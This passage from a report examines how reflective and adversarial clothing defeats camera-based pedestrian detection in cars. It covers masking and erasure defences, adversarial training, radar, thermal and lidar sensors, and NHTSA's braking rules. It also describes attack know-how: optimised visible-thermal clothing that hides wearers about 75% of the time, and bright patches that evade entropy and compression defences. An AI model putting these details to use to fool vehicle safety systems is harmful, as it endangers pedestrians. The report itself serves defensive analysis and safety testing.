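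The masking defense guarantees mathematically that no patch up to the assumed size can change the final answer, provided the classifier is right under every possible pair of masks. Six mask positions across and six down give 36 masks and 630 pairs to check.

Tsuruoka and colleagues report that PatchCleanser corrected none of the attacked traffic signs and couldn't guarantee the answer for any sign, attacked or not. It also reduced recognition of the unaltered stop sign from 100% to 0%, though the unaltered speed-limit sign was still recognised. Their explanation is that a sign's meaning depends on its whole face, so a stop sign that has lost a letter or two may not be recognisable, whereas a cat with a hidden ear still is.

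PatchCleanser's settings may have contributed to its failure. The researchers used the default, which assumes patches up to 32 pixels across, or about 2% of the area of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for this defence. Their patches covered between 6.25% and 18.75% of the sign's box, so a mask could easily have left part of a patch showing. The settings don't explain the failure on the unaltered stop sign, and larger masks would have hidden even more of that sign.

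Masking might suit pedestrians better than signs, because a person is still recognizable with part of the torso hidden. This would require the attack to use one compact patch, though. Chen and colleagues scatter 13 patches over the body, and a mask big enough to hide them all would hide most of the pedestrian. The strips on work clothes are spread over the body in the same way.

Another approach is to find the patches and erase them. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* tested three defences of this kind and five general ones, which included compressing the image, reducing its number of brightness levels and training the detector on attacked images. The clothing, made of printed fabric and aluminium film, still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each defence.

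Reflective patches could be even harder for some of these methods to counter. Jedi, one of the three, looks for areas of unusually high entropy, meaning the dense, irregular detail typical of printed adversarial patterns, but a saturated white patch has almost no detail. Compression removes fine texture, so a large white square would come through nearly unchanged.

Bright patches are easy to find because they are among the brightest things in the picture, but deciding how to respond is difficult because safety vests, road signs and marker posts are just as bright. Erasing the bright areas wouldn't restore texture that glare had already destroyed. A car could instead slow down for any unexplained group of bright shapes at body height near its path. That would protect people in work clothes as well as people wearing adversarial patches, but the car would also slow down for some marker posts.

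### Training on reflective clothing

If detectors fail because their training data includes few examples of reflective clothing at night, adding more should help. In simulation, fine-tuning made Chen and colleagues' attack less successful, but it still worked 67% of the time against RetinaNet. Only 200 of the added images simulated headlights, which is too few to show what thorough training would achieve, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the people in those images wore anything reflective.

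A useful training set would need photographs of real material, taken from a car at many distances, because the contrast between patch and clothing changes as the car approaches. White squares pasted into photographs would teach the detector the wrong appearance, at least for dull or worn material. The set should also include signs, posts and other reflective objects with nobody near them. Otherwise the detector may learn to treat anything bright as a person, and the car will brake for signs and posts. Niu and colleagues' results with a fine-tuned near-infrared detector showed that the training images also need to be varied.

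Training detectors to recognise people in ordinary safety clothing is easier than training them to resist deliberate attacks. Standards fix the width and rough position of the reflective strips, so these stay the same when a carmaker updates its software. An attacker, however, can search again for positions that fool the newer detector. Training would make deliberate attacks harder, perhaps much harder, but each improvement must be tested against a new search before it can be called a defence.

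Showing that training has worked takes more trials than any published track test contains. To be 95% confident that a car misses fewer than 1% of people in reflective clothing, a tester would need about 300 independent approaches with no misses. Recorded video and simulation could supply most of these approaches, and testers could use track tests to check whether the video and simulation are realistic.

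### Sensors that don't depend on headlamps

A second sensor helps if reflective material doesn't disturb it in the same way. The table compares three candidates by what they measure.

| Sensor | What it measures | Likely effect of reflective material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from radio echoes | Small, because the beads and prisms are far smaller than the waves | Poor at telling people from other objects |
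| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Small, because headlamp light plays no part | Little contrast when clothes and background are equally warm |
| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time of laser pulses | Large, because the material returns the laser light too | Very strong echoes can distort shapes |

Retroreflective material doesn't retroreflect automotive radar, because its beads and prisms measure a fraction of a millimetre while the radar waves are about 4 mm long. The metal behind glass beads may change the echo somewhat. However, radar has difficulty identifying what it detects. For example, a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, crossing at 5 km/h, approaches the car only about 0.2 m/s faster than a lamp post in the same place. The swing of the pedestrian's arms and legs adds a faint signature, but a system that can't detect it reliably still depends on the camera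 to identify pedestrians.

Trusting the radar alone would cause more unnecessary braking. American truck drivers already complain of emergency braking set off by guardrails and the shadows of bridges, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the trade magazine Land Line. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating one make of truck since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road.

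A thermal camera works without headlamps. Glass and plastic absorb and emit heat radiation much as cloth does, so reflective tape should look similar to the garment, perhaps slightly cooler. But the camera can't sit behind the windscreen, because glass blocks this radiation. Carmakers would also have to pay for an extra sensor that few cars have today.

Lidar emits its own light, and its laser and receiver are close together, so a reflective patch returns far more light to a lidar than to the car's camera. If the laser and receiver are 2 cm apart, the observation angle at 20 m is under 0.1°. The strong echo makes the wearer hard to miss, but it can also overload the receiver and spread false points around the patch. The car would then detect an object but might misjudge its shape, which is a much less serious error for emergency braking than missing the wearer.

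How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines it with the camera. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian in 36.7% of frames and a thermal camera independently misses the pedestrian in 10%. If the car accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses the pedestrian in 0.367 × 0.1 ≈ 3.7% of frames. If it requires detections from both, it misses the pedestrian in 1 − 0.633 × 0.9 ≈ 43%, which is worse than the camera alone. An engineer might still choose the second rule because it produces fewer false alarms.

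An attacker can also try to break the assumption of independence. The visible-thermal clothing study, published in May 2026, tested clothing designed to fool both kinds of camera at once. Each spot on the clothing carries either printed colour, which affects the ordinary camera, or aluminium film, which gives off little heat radiation and looks cold to the thermal camera. The researchers optimised the colours and film layout together. They attacked detectors that merge the two images before, midway through or at the end of analysis, as well as a pair of separate detectors.

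In simulation, the clothing hid its wearer 99.6% of the time on average. Five volunteers then wore real versions indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 m from the cameras. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images merged early | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Images merged halfway | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
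| Results merged at the end | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern made practically no difference, so nearly all of the effect comes from the pattern's design. Merging the images offered no protection. The pattern has to suit the detector. In simulation, one made for early merging fooled the separate detectors only 1% of the time, but one optimised on all four arrangements together succeeded 76 to 99% of the time on detectors the researchers hadn't used in the design.

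The clothing is visibly strange by day, and it was tested without headlamps or moving cars, so the tests don't show that reflective patches would defeat a car with a thermal camera. A patch that works by returning headlamp light has no obvious way to hide body heat. A thermal camera should therefore help a car detect pedestrians wearing reflective patches or ordinary safety clothing, as long as the car brakes when that camera detects someone. An attacker who knows about the thermal camera can design for it, but would have to give up some of the stealth that makes reflective patches attractive.

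### What the tests require

Carmakers design braking systems to pass tests, so the tests can work as a countermeasure. IIHS normally tests with an adult mannequin in plain clothes, so a system can score well without being tested on reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey propose adding outfits that change how conspicuous the mannequin is and how its shape appears.

Testing detection systems with varied reflective clothing would mainly protect people in ordinary safety clothing. No test can include every pattern an attacker might find, but a system that copes with varied clothing should be harder to fool with any one pattern. If testers always used the same reflective vest, carmakers could tune their software to it. Drawing the outfit from a larger set on the day of the test would prevent this.

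The extra work need not be large. If a car fails half the time, ten runs with a reflective outfit would almost certainly show at least one failure. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance is about two in three. The same car would also need control runs with plain clothing.

Consumer ratings can change faster than the law. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018, and IIHS followed in 2022. The US government's five-star ratings were due to cover pedestrian AEB from the 2026 model year. NHTSA has delayed this until the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that it had published the pedestrian test procedures late, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5 Star Safety Ratings new crash prevention rules until 2027*.

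The American legal requirement is FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers collisions between vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. In November 2024, the agency corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024), but refused most of the other changes carmakers had requested.

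The deadline for the automatic emergency braking mandate is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The 2029 date stands until the agency completes the change, although the headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. NHTSA is also asking for comments on possible technical amendments, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Safety groups could use their comments to ask for reflective clothing in the tests. The industry's lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

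NHTSA proposed the delay because its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that the systems perform poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Carmakers are thus still having trouble meeting the standard's requirements for darkness, even without the added problem of reflective clothing. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). Whichever date applies, the standard covers only newly built vehicles, so cars like the Honda and the Mazda from the track tests could stay on the road for many years without having to meet it.
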